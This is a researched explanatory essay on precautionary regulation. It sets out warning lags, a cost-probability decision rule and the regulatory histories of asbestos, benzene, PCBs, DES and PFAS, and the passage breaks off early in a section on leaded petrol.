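# Early warnings heeded and ignored: what the record of precautionary regulation shows

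## What counts as an early warning, a missed hazard and a false alarm?

Precautionary regulation restricts a product, substance or activity suspected of causing serious harm, without waiting for proof. The rules that permit or require it are collectively called the precautionary principle. West German officials developed the idea in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight. Lawmakers have since written it into environmental treaties, European Union law and, in 2005, the French constitution.

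Supporters of precautionary regulation cite hazards such as asbestos, which stayed in wide use for decades after the first reports of injury, while critics cite scares that proved unfounded and what regulators wasted on them. These historical examples help only if both sides agree on when a warning began and what makes it right or wrong.

### Warnings and lags

An early warning is the first credible, documented evidence or argument that an activity may cause a specific harm. The warning lag is the time between that warning and effective regulatory action. Much of the evidence on lags comes from two collections of case histories published by the European Environment Agency in 2001 and 2013. In the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), specialists dated the first warnings about 14 hazards and traced what governments did about them. They dated the first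 reports of radiation injury to 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and the warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer) to 1974.

Choosing the start and end dates of a lag takes judgement. Harremoës and colleagues concede that some people would date the important clues about CFCs earlier than 1974. It is also easier to judge a warning credible in hindsight, once it is clear which of many warnings was right. For the end date, a weak rule that leaves exposure unchanged hardly counts as effective action, even if it is on the statute book.

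Warnings about one substance can also come at different times for different hazards. The 1898 warning about asbestos concerned the dust, but mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, remained a complete surprise until 1959, according to *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection. Measuring the lag from the earliest warning about the substance therefore gives a longer result than measuring it separately for each disease.

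A warning also does not always reach the people who could act on it. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the 2001 collection, distinguishes "institutional ignorance", where someone in society has the information but decision-makers do not, from ignorance that everyone shares. A long delay before action may therefore reflect poor communication as well as reluctance to act.

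### Four possible outcomes

A hazard is real or it is not, and a regulator acts in time or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Regulator acts in time | Regulator does nothing, or acts late |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard is real | Harm avoided or reduced | Missed hazard (false negative) |
| Hazard is not real | Regulatory false positive | False alarm without regulation |

A false alarm is any warning that later proves unfounded, so the term covers the whole bottom row. A regulatory false positive is a false alarm that led to regulation before later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the suspected hazard was harmless. This test is strict, but there is still room for dispute over individual cases. A hazard counts as missed only if someone had warned of it. CFCs in 1960 do not qualify, because nobody had yet suggested that they could harm the ozone layer.

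Placing a case in the table requires knowing whether the hazard was real, which can take decades. A case is easy to misclassify when nobody has studied the hazard. British officials identified BSE ("mad cow disease") in 1986, but research into whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile, the European Environment Agency recounts, the government kept citing a lack of evidence without looking for any.

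Statisticians use "false positive" and "false negative" in a related but different sense, to describe the results of studies. By convention, researchers report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result that large less than one time in 20, or one in 100. They have traditionally worried less about overlooking real effects, although small samples and poor records of exposure make that error common. The European Environment Agency concludes that science is biased towards missing hazards.

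That seems right for field studies with few observations, but not for all regulatory science. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed possible carcinogens, it used data from the most sensitive sex, strain and species of test animal, according to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*. Choices like that raise the estimate of risk, so the direction of the bias depends on which stage of the process one examines.

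### Versions of the precautionary principle

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), has noted that there is no definition that everyone accepts. Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what, and three texts cover most of the range of positions.

The mildest is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars states that face "threats of serious or irreversible damage" from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This removes one excuse for delay but does not require any particular measure. It also does not mention the burden of proof, which therefore stays where existing law puts it.

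In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the precautionary principle. According to the convenor's account, SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost-effectiveness, though those applying the principle must examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. The burden of proof falls on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The participants left open how much proof the proponent must provide, which is a large gap because nobody can prove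 that something is harmless in every respect.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between the two. Under it, officials should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and may act when that evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that effects could be dangerous and inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen. Their measures must be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and remain open to review as the science develops. Funding research or deciding to do nothing can also count as a precautionary response.

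The European Commission says the burden of proof depends on the kind of product. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before they can sell them, so the law treats these products as hazardous until the maker shows otherwise. For other products, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. Regulators can shift the burden of proof to the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

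An objection to the Wingspread wording therefore does not necessarily apply to the other two. EPRS reports that most experts think the principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

This literature distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance by what assessors know. Under risk, they know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Under uncertainty, they can name the harm but have no sound basis for a probability. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of the harm.

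The European Environment Agency gives dated examples of risk, uncertainty and ignorance. It classes asbestos as a risk from 1930, so action after that date was ordinary prevention of a known danger. It classes antibiotics in animal feed as an uncertainty from 1965, because resistance in humans was plausible but no one could say how probable it was. The effect of CFCs on the ozone layer counts as ignorance until 1974. Under this scheme, an early warning moves a hazard from ignorance to uncertainty.

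The European Commission and the European Environment Agency disagree about whether precaution can do anything before that point. The Commission requires that someone has already identified a potentially dangerous effect. The agency extends its definition of precaution to ignorance. One objection is that every new product has unknown effects, so a regulator could never stop taking precautions. The agency's answer is to screen for properties that would make any unexpected harm worse, such as persistence in the environment and accumulation in living tissue. This screen could have flagged CFCs, which chemists knew from the outset were persistent. But it would probably have missed DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to pregnant women and that had completely unexpected effects on their children.

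### Levels of proof

After a warning, someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Courts have long used different standards of evidence for different purposes. The European Environment Agency puts legal and regulatory standards on one scale and gives each a rough probability.

| Level of proof | Approximate probability | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90–99% | Criminal conviction |
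| Sufficient scientific evidence | 65–90% | Trade restriction to protect health under World Trade Organization rules |
| Balance of probabilities | 33–65% | Many civil lawsuits |
| Reasonable grounds for concern | 33–65% | The European Commission's 2000 communication |
| Scientific suspicion of risk | 10–33% | Restriction of a chemical under Sweden's 1973 law |
| Low risk | 1–10% | Household fire insurance |

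The percentages are illustrations, and none deserves much weight on its own. The European Commission attached no number to "reasonable grounds for concern", and it seems odd to equate that phrase with the balance of probabilities, because a regulator can surely have reasonable grounds for concern about something that is probably harmless.

The level of proof and the burden of proof are separate choices, and the Swedish law set both. Regulators needed only a scientific suspicion of risk to act against a chemical, but a manufacturer who wanted to clear it had to show beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe.

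Some critics say precaution requires no evidence at all. They cite a 1990 declaration in which the North Sea governments promised to act against certain pollutants despite having "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link" with any damage. The European Environment Agency replies that governments can have some evidence of a link without having enough to prove it. This is a fair reading of the sentence, though the drafters did not specify the minimum evidence needed to act.

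The statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 that the standard of evidence for acting should depend on what happens if the decision is wrong. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", because little would be lost if it proved safe. He wanted "very strong evidence" before making people give up cigarettes or the fuel they liked to burn at home.

### A simple rule for when to act

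Bradford Hill's idea has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a restriction costs C whether or not the hazard is real, and that it prevents harm H if the hazard is real. Let p be the probability that it is. Acting costs C. Doing nothing costs H with probability p, so the expected loss is p × H. Acting is cheaper on average when p × H is greater than C, which means when

p > C/H.

If a restriction costs €10 million and the possible harm is €200 million, or 20 times as much, the threshold is a probability of 1/20, or 5%. At a probability of 3%, the expected harm is €6 million, so the regulator should hold off. At 8% it is €16 million, so the regulator should act, even though the substance is probably harmless.

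This 5% threshold is the probability that the hazard exists, and it falls in the lowest band of the agency's scale, with fire insurance. It is unrelated to the 1-in-20 convention for statistical significance, which concerns how often chance would produce a result if there were no effect. By the same rule, waiting for a probability of 90% makes sense only if the harm is only about 1.1 times the cost of preventing it.

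The economist Talbot Page applied this kind of reasoning to environmental hazards in 1978. As the National Academies summarise his analysis, a regulator needs to know the cost and probability of both a false positive and a false negative. In the notation above, a false positive wastes C, and a false negative loses H − C, because the regulator saved the cost of acting. Acting is better when p × (H − C) exceeds (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to the same threshold as before, p > C/H. Page found that balancing the two errors is clearly better than any policy that aims only to avoid one of them.

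He also thought that environmental hazards typically combine modest benefits with potentially catastrophic harm. For things that people can easily forgo or replace, such as food colourings or CFC propellants in spray cans, he thought "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety should be enough to treat them as hazardous. The National Academies point out that this conclusion assumes the harm far outweighs the cost of control, the regulator has no better use for the same money and attention, and removing the hazard creates no significant new one. If a substitute's expected harm equals the cost of the restriction, the threshold in the example doubles to 10%.

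Page's scheme also classes substances as either dangerous or safe, although potency and exposure vary by degree. Setting an exposure limit slightly too high or too low does little net harm, because the gain on one side largely offsets the loss on the other. The National Academies acknowledge that this may not hold for biotechnology or climate change.

A more basic objection is that the rule needs numbers that may not exist. Under uncertainty there is no agreed p, and under ignorance there is no H either. The European Environment Agency says no one can credibly reduce the pros and cons of a decision to a single figure. Page thought that simple legal rules of thumb might come closer to minimising expected costs than elaborate calculation. A rough range is often enough, since a regulator who believes p is between 10% and 40% does not need a more precise estimate when the threshold is 5%.

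The rule also adds up costs regardless of who bears them. Harremoës and colleagues observe that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of inaction come later and spread across many people. Two policies with the same expected cost can differ greatly in fairness if one leaves the loss with workers who had no say. Page (1981), in *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act*, accepted that a complete account would have to include equity as well as the minimisation of expected costs.

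Finally, the rule offers only two choices, act now or never, although a regulator can often wait and learn more. Page's 1981 paper included testing as an option. Under the US law he was writing about, the EPA could at the time require tests on a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk, but it could regulate the chemical only after finding that it "presents or will present" one.

In the example, if the probability that the substance is hazardous is exactly 5%, acting now costs €10 million and never acting has the same expected cost. With a perfect test, the regulator would restrict the substance only if it proved hazardous, at an expected cost of €0.5 million, so the test is worth up to €9.5 million.

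The test is worth less if some of the harm becomes irreversible while it runs. The European Commission notes that when effects appear ten or twenty years after exposure, regulators can reduce them only by acting at the time of exposure. If half the harm became unavoidable during the test, the expected cost of waiting would rise to €5.5 million and the value of the test would fall to €4.5 million. Actual tests are worth even less because, as Page stressed, tests of toxic substances often have low statistical power and miss real effects.

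## How long did warnings about asbestos, benzene, PCBs and DES go unheeded?

Asbestos, benzene, PCBs and DES are among the best-documented missed hazards. Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol. PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls) are oily or waxy chemicals that manufacturers used mainly as insulators in electrical equipment. In all four cases, warnings came decades before regulators took effective action, but the length of the delay depends heavily on which warning one counts from.

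| Substance | Starting event | Action | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Factory inspector reports lung injuries, 1898 | British ban takes effect, 1999 | 101 years |
| Asbestos | Doctors link it to mesothelioma, 1960 | British ban takes effect, 1999 | 39 years |
| Asbestos | Doctors link it to mesothelioma, 1960 | US rule against remaining uses of white asbestos, 2024 | 64 years |
| Benzene | Reports of bone-marrow poisoning, 1897 | US workplace limit of 1 part per million, 1987 | 90 years |
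| Benzene | First leukaemia case, 1928 | Same US limit, 1987 | 59 years |
| Benzene | First study of a defined group of benzene workers, 1977 | Same US limit, 1987 | 10 years |
| PCBs | Animal tests confirm liver damage, 1937 | US production ends, 1979 | 42 years |
| PCBs | Unknown molecules found in sea eagles, 1966 | US production ends, 1979 | 13 years |
| DES | Cancers in laboratory animals, 1938 | US withdraws approval for use in pregnancy, 1971 | 33 years |
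| DES | Large trial finds no benefit, 1953 | Same withdrawal, 1971 | 18 years |
| DES | Study links it to cancer in daughters, April 1971 | Same withdrawal, November 1971 | 7 months |

The long lags are measured from weaker evidence or from evidence of a different disease, while the short ones leave out years when people were already falling ill.

### Asbestos

Commercial asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, dates the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos among four dusty trades under observation for their "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers". Doctors had attributed lung injuries to the work, and a government medical inspector who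 examined the dust under a microscope saw sharp, glass-like particles. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. No one acted on these reports, although no one had refuted them.

In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry did not check the man's story and left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. The same year, a French factory inspector reported deaths among asbestos textile workers. Gee and Greenberg put the number at about 50, while Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001) gives 16 in one factory's first five years, and either number was enough to justify a proper survey.

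By then it was clear that the dust could injure lungs, but nobody knew how often it did. Deane had written that only comparative statistics on mortality or health would be convincing proof, and that inspectors had no time to collect them. Britain did not carry out such a survey for three decades. Its Factory Department looked at the matter again in 1912 and 1917 and found insufficient evidence for further action. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers. Insurers can act on weaker evidence because they lose little by refusing a policy.

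The survey finally came in 1930. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. None of those employed for less than four years had it, compared with 66% of those employed for 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the survey covered only current workers, not those who had left because of ill health.

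The government responded within a year with the world's first asbestos dust regulations, 33 years after Deane's report. The lag is seven years if measured from the 1924 death of Nellie Kershaw, a Rochdale asbestos spinner, which Newman Taylor, in *The Asbestos Story*, treats as the beginning of public awareness. Historians broadly agree, according to Bartrip's *Too little too late*, that regulation arrived long after people understood the hazards. The 1931 rules are also hard to count as effective action, because they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, ignored insulation workers and others who used the product, and led to just two prosecutions in 37 years.

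Meanwhile, asbestos turned out to be more dangerous than anyone in 1931 had reason to think. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared during the 1930s, and Germany made workers with the disease eligible for compensation in 1943. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that asbestos workers in Rochdale with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. Directors of Turner Brothers, the company that had commissioned his study, tried to suppress it.

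Doctors in South Africa then traced the histories of 47 patients with mesothelioma, normally a very rare cancer, and found that 45 had been near asbestos, including some who had played on mine waste as children. Their 1960 paper suggested that a few months of exposure might be enough to cause it. By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, and asbestos lung cancer after 20 to 25. Factories reduced their dust levels in the meantime, so studies described conditions that no longer existed, and companies could argue that current ones were safe. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". In 1955 nobody could measure the cancer risk under recent conditions, but that was not evidence of safety. The problem hardly applied to insulation workers, whose exposure remained severe. Irving Selikoff,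 an American doctor, examined 392 of them with at least 20 years' exposure and found asbestosis in 339.

Britain tightened its asbestos rules in 1969, but the new exposure limit took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis even at the limit. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999. The EU adopted a ban the same year and gave member states until 2005 to comply.

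The best-known estimate of the harm also comes from Peto, who forecast in 1999 that about 250,000 people in the EU would develop mesothelioma over the next 35 years. Gee and Greenberg put the total at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths when lung cancer and asbestosis are included. Some of these deaths would have occurred even if governments had acted promptly in the 1960s.

A Dutch study for Greenpeace compared the actual asbestos ban of 1993 with a hypothetical ban in 1965. It estimated that the earlier ban would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected between 1969 and 2030 and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. These estimates depend on how much of the later exposure came from asbestos already in buildings by 1965, which a ban on new uses would have left in place.

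Asbestos also had benefits, which should be weighed against its harms. One writer claimed in 1919 that it could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. *The Lancet* still argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. By then the argument was much weaker. Some US oil refineries had used mineral wool insulation since the 1940s, and substitutes for most other uses existed by the 1970s.

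In the United States, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned the ban two years later, holding that the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Congress removed that test from the law in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA issued a new rule banning the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. The agency considered rewriting this rule but dropped the idea in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

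Chemical industry associations challenged the 2024 rule as too strict, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups challenged it as too lax. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026. Judge Engelhardt (2026) explained in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the challengers had established standing, which requires a concrete injury that the court could remedy. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the rule is the first asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act to survive an appeal.

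The judges did not consider whether the ban was justified, however, and another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits. The dismissal is therefore a poor guide to how courts would treat the next chemical ban. The rule also leaves asbestos in existing buildings in place.

### Benzene

In 1897 the Swedish researcher Santessen reported aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow fails to make enough blood cells, among young women who worked with benzene. French doctors described haemorrhaging in a dry-cleaning worker the same year. *Benzene*, Infante's chapter in the 2001 collection, treats the chemical as a known bone-marrow poison from then on.

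Industry used far more benzene after the First World War, and researchers began to measure its effects on workers. Greenburg and colleagues surveyed 12 US plants in 1926 and found abnormally low white blood cell counts in 32% of the workers, at concentrations of 90 parts per million (ppm) and above. Greenburg recommended replacing benzene with other solvents. The first published case of leukaemia linked to benzene appeared in 1928, in a pharmaceutical worker whose job the company already considered dangerous. The company rotated workers out of that job every month, which shortened each person's exposure but spread the risk over more people.

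By 1939 researchers had reported one benzene poisoning at less than 25 ppm and another at less than 10. Even so, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body that recommends workplace limits, set its limit at 100 ppm in 1946. It lowered the limit to 50 ppm in 1947, 35 in 1948 and 25 in 1957.

The American Petroleum Institute's *API Toxicological Review Benzene* (1948), prepared at the Harvard School of Public Health, concluded that the only absolutely safe exposure was zero, but recommended a limit of 50 ppm or less. Infante thinks committees chose limits industry could easily meet, and cites an investigation by Castleman and Ziem that blamed corporate influence.

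Many employers ignored even these limits. Italian printing and shoe workers breathed 200 to 500 ppm of benzene from the 1940s through the 1960s, and two clinics treated more than 200 of them for blood disease, including 34 for acute leukaemia. Turkish shoemakers switched to benzene-based glue in 1961 because it was cheap and practical. By the mid-1970s an epidemic of aplastic anaemia and leukaemia was apparent among them.

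These workers fell ill at concentrations that doctors had known for decades were poisonous. Infante concludes that the precautionary principle is "not relevant" to benzene in the workplace. For high exposures he is surely right, because acting on what was already known would have been enough to protect the workers.

The harm from lower exposures to benzene was uncertain. Until 1977 the case against benzene depended on reports of individual patients, which cannot show how much more common leukaemia is among exposed workers. That year Infante and colleagues published a study of workers who made Pliofilm, a rubberised food wrap, and had generally worked within the exposure limits recommended at the time. They had five to ten times the expected risk of leukaemia.

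The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) responded within months with an emergency standard that would have cut the legal limit for benzene from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. The American Petroleum Institute went to court, arguing that nobody had shown an increased risk of leukaemia below 10 ppm. An appeals court suspended the emergency standard and later struck down the permanent standard OSHA issued in 1978.

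In July 1980 the Supreme Court sided with the industry. OSHA's policy had been to reduce exposure to any carcinogen to the lowest feasible level. The Court held that the agency must first find that a workplace poses a significant risk, preferably by estimating it numerically, and that the new standard would reduce that risk. The justices said this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", but suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance of death significant. OSHA has used that figure as a benchmark since.

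In terms of the decision rule p > C/H, the Court wanted an estimate of the expected harm before OSHA imposed the cost. That seems reasonable, but the estimates took years and remained highly uncertain. OSHA eventually issued the same 1 ppm limit in 1987. It calculated that a working lifetime at that level would still cause 10 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. Another analyst, who used updated data on the Pliofilm workers and counted only some types of leukaemia, obtained estimates from 0.02 to 5.1. Infante argues that the updated data introduced a bias.

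Infante and DiStasio estimated in 1988 that the ten-year delay would eventually cause 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another cancer, among US workers. Both numbers depend on OSHA's risk assessment. If deaths scale with the estimated risk, the rival analysis would cut the leukaemia figure by at least about half, and possibly to almost nothing. Infante is also defending a conclusion from his own research. But later studies of Chinese workers found increased risks of blood cancers at average exposures of around 1 ppm, which supports his side. OSHA could not have known those results in 1977, so its first standard was precautionary in a way that earlier action on benzene would not have been.

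Most European and North American countries now set benzene exposure limits of 0.5 to 1 ppm, according to the trade magazine OHS (2022). The argument over low exposures continues. *Uncovered* (2023), an investigation by the campaign group Transport & Environment, accuses an oil-industry research body of helping lobbyists resist tighter European limits.

### PCBs

Manufacturers began mass-producing PCBs in 1929. The chemicals resisted heat and were less flammable than the products they replaced, so they seemed to make electrical equipment safer. Koppe and Keys's *PCBs and the precautionary principle* begins its timeline in 1899, when doctors identified chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, in workers who handled chlorinated chemicals. That was 30 years before commercial production of PCBs, so it was at best a warning about related chemicals.

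Warnings about PCBs are better dated from 1936, when several workers exposed to the chemicals at the Halowax Corporation in New York developed chloracne and three died. Autopsies on two of the dead found severe liver damage. Halowax asked Cecil Drinker, a Harvard researcher, to investigate, and his test rats also developed severe liver damage. In 1937 he presented the results at a meeting that included Halowax, General Electric, the US producer Monsanto and public health officials. The president of Halowax closed the meeting by stressing the need to avoid "mob hysteria" among the workers.

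Koppe and Keys write that this information largely stayed within the industry. That cannot be the whole explanation, because federal and state officials were present and Drinker published his findings the same year.

His evidence was also harder to interpret than it looks in hindsight. Halowax's products combined PCBs with chlorinated naphthalenes, which are toxic too. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, the company's president said the trouble started only when Halowax moved to more heavily chlorinated mixtures. An official in 1937 had good reason to protect factory workers from the fumes, but little to suggest that PCBs would turn up in wildlife.

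Søren Jensen, a Swedish chemist, discovered PCBs in wildlife by accident. In 1966, while studying the pesticide DDT, he noticed unknown molecules in the muscle of white-tailed sea eagles. The molecules survived boiling in concentrated sulphuric acid, and the eagles contained far more of them than fish from the same areas. Jensen needed two more years to show that they were PCBs, and in 1969 he published evidence of high concentrations across much of the Baltic's wildlife.

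In 1968, PCBs apparently leaked from a heating pipe into rice oil at a Japanese factory and poisoned about 1,800 people. Victims developed chloracne, headaches and chronic bronchitis. The poisoning showed that PCBs could seriously injure people, although heating had probably turned some of the PCBs into more toxic compounds called dibenzofurans.

Monsanto has maintained in court that it found out about PCBs in the environment in 1966 and then acted responsibly. *Anniston, Alabama*, an account by the campaign group EWG, disputes this. Around 1969 the company was publicly denying that PCBs were highly toxic and questioning whether the residues in marine life were PCBs. In its internal plan of that year, it accepted that the problem involved the entire United States, Canada and parts of Europe, and would surely spread to other regions. In the same document, it ruled out stopping production because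 this would cause "profits to cease and liability to soar".

Governments moved fairly quickly once the environmental evidence was public. Sweden banned "open" uses of PCBs, such as paints and sealants, in 1972, six years after Jensen's first observation and three years after his paper. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to do the same in 1973. The US Congress included a section on PCBs in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and US production ended in 1979. Some eastern European countries kept producing them on a large scale until the mid-1980s. The EU did not require the elimination of PCBs from existing equipment until 1996, when it set a deadline of 2010.

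Some of the harm from PCBs was unforeseeable even in the 1970s. Toxicologists did not yet understand that the number and position of the chlorine atoms affect toxicity. In 1971 Monsanto reduced the chlorine content of its mixtures, believing this made them less toxic, which proved an oversimplification. Evidence that lower exposures harm unborn children emerged only in the 1980s and 1990s. But chemists did know early on that PCBs hardly break down, so the effects of any mistake about their toxicity would last a long time. Manufacturers had produced about 1.5 million tonnes by 1988, excluding the Soviet Union and China, and much of what escaped cannot be recovered.

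Nobody has produced a credible total for the damage from PCBs. The worst cases are the mass poisonings, including a second one in Taiwan in 1979 that affected 2,000 people. A quarter of the children born to poisoned mothers there died before the age of four. American researchers studied the effects of lower exposures in children whose mothers had eaten fish from Lake Michigan. At age 11, those most exposed before birth were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading. Nearly 80% of female seals in the Baltic were infertile by the 1970s, though they also carried high levels of DDT. Koppe and Keys suggest that PCBs could explain a substantial part of children's behavioural problems and respiratory disease, which is more than this evidence supports.

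### DES

Unlike the other three, DES was a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women, and it did not work. The British chemist Charles Dodds and colleagues synthesised it in 1938. It was cheap and potent. Within a year or so, researchers had reported that it caused cancer in laboratory animals.

Falling oestrogen levels are a consequence of miscarriage, but doctors at the time believed they were the cause. Olive and George Smith, two researchers in Boston, ran several trials without control groups and reported that DES helped. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it to prevent miscarriage in 1947.

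William Dieckmann and colleagues ran a proper test of DES in Chicago. They randomly assigned about 1,600 pregnant women to the drug or a placebo and compared their rates of miscarriage and other complications. In 1953 they reported no statistically significant differences and concluded that DES was ineffective. A smaller trial had the same result. When Brackbill and Berendes reanalysed the Chicago data in 1978, they found that DES had increased the risk of the outcomes it was supposed to prevent. Ibarreta and Swan point out in *The DES story* that the methods used in the reanalysis had been available in 1953.

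The trials should have ended the use of DES in pregnancy without any need to predict its side effects. Before 1953, a regulator who believed the Smiths would have expected a ban to cause more miscarriages. After 1953, a ban would have deprived patients of no benefit, so C in the decision rule was close to zero and even a slight suspicion of harm was enough to justify a ban. Manufacturers still promoted DES, and one advertised it for routine use "in all pregnancies". Two doctors who found it useless had complained in 1952 that it took "a courageous physician to refuse this medication".

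In 1970 Arthur Herbst and a colleague described seven young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer their Boston hospital had never seen in that age group. To look for a cause, Herbst's team matched each of these patients, and an eighth, with four women who did not have the cancer, and compared the mothers' histories. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the 32 other mothers had.

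The study had only eight cases, but in seven of the eight groups of five, exactly one woman had been exposed to DES, and each time she was the patient. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the exposed woman would have a one-in-five chance of being the patient in each group, so the chance of this happening in all seven is (1/5)⁷, or one in 78,125. A second study confirmed the finding within months. The FDA declared in November 1971, seven months after Herbst's paper, that doctors must not use DES in pregnancy.

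Doctors discovered the link to DES partly by luck. The Smiths had done their early work at the same hospital, so local use of the drug was high and the cases clustered there. Ibarreta and Swan think that if seven patients had gone to seven different hospitals, doctors might never have made the connection.

Many other countries could have acted on the same evidence at the same time but did not. The Netherlands warned against DES in pregnancy in 1974 and France in 1977. There are reports of its use in Spain as late as 1983, and doctors in Mexico, Uganda and Poland still prescribed it to pregnant women in the early 1990s.

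An estimated 2 to 6 million American women took DES while pregnant. The cancer affected fewer than one in 1,000 of their daughters, and an international registry had recorded fewer than 800 cases by about 2000. Malformations of the uterus and cervix were far more common and raised the daughters' risks of miscarriage, ectopic pregnancy and premature birth. Some sons had genital abnormalities, but researchers have studied sons much less than daughters.

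The European Environment Agency says these effects came as a complete surprise. That is true of the cancer, since nobody had previously identified a substance that caused cancer in people by crossing the placenta, but it is less true of reproductive harm in general. In 1939 researchers showed that oestrogens disrupted the sexual development of unborn rats. Bernard Laplan, a doctor who believed in DES, cited that work in 1948 when he warned of possible "latent effects on the reproductive and endocrine system of the infant".

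### PFAS

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are thousands of synthetic chemicals found in products such as non-stick coatings, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. They are called "forever chemicals" because they or their breakdown products persist for so long. As with PCBs, manufacturers had evidence of a problem before the public did. By 1981 DuPont had blood tests showing that PFOA, a PFAS it used in making Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. The EPA later accused the company of failing to report this and other information. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in civil penalties, without admitting liability.

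The first national US limits on PFAS in drinking water came in April 2024. The lag for PFOA is 43 years if the warning was DuPont's blood tests, or 24 years if it was 3M's announcement in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, another common PFAS, which had been found in the blood of the general population.

US policy has since tightened in some ways and loosened in others. In May 2025 the EPA said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give water suppliers two more years, until 2031, to meet them. It planned to rescind the limits on several other PFAS. The agency also classes PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which can make polluters pay for clean-up. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reports that a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from industry groups, which argued that the EPA had no legal basis for this classification.

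The EU restricted PFOS in 2006, and its drinking-water limits for PFAS began to apply in January 2026. In 2023 authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting the whole class of PFAS, with exemptions for some uses. The European Chemicals Agency planned to finish its scientific evaluation by the end of 2026, after which the European Commission would have to draft the restriction and member states would have to approve it.

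The American limits and the European proposal depend on different kinds of evidence. There is now enough research on PFOA and PFOS to treat them as known hazards. Toxicologists have tested few of the other PFAS as thoroughly, so the case for restricting them rests largely on their persistence and chemical resemblance to the ones that proved harmful.

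## Why did leaded petrol outlast its first warnings by decades?

The first warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. They reached senior officials and then the front pages, and in 1925 the US government held a conference about them. Leaded petrol still became the standard motor fuel in most of the world, and drivers in Algeria could buy it until 2021.

### The first warnings and the worker deaths

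In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead, a few grams, in a gallon of petrol prevented "knock", the premature ignition that limited engine power. Lead was already a well-known poison that builds up in the body. In October 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of a "serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets.

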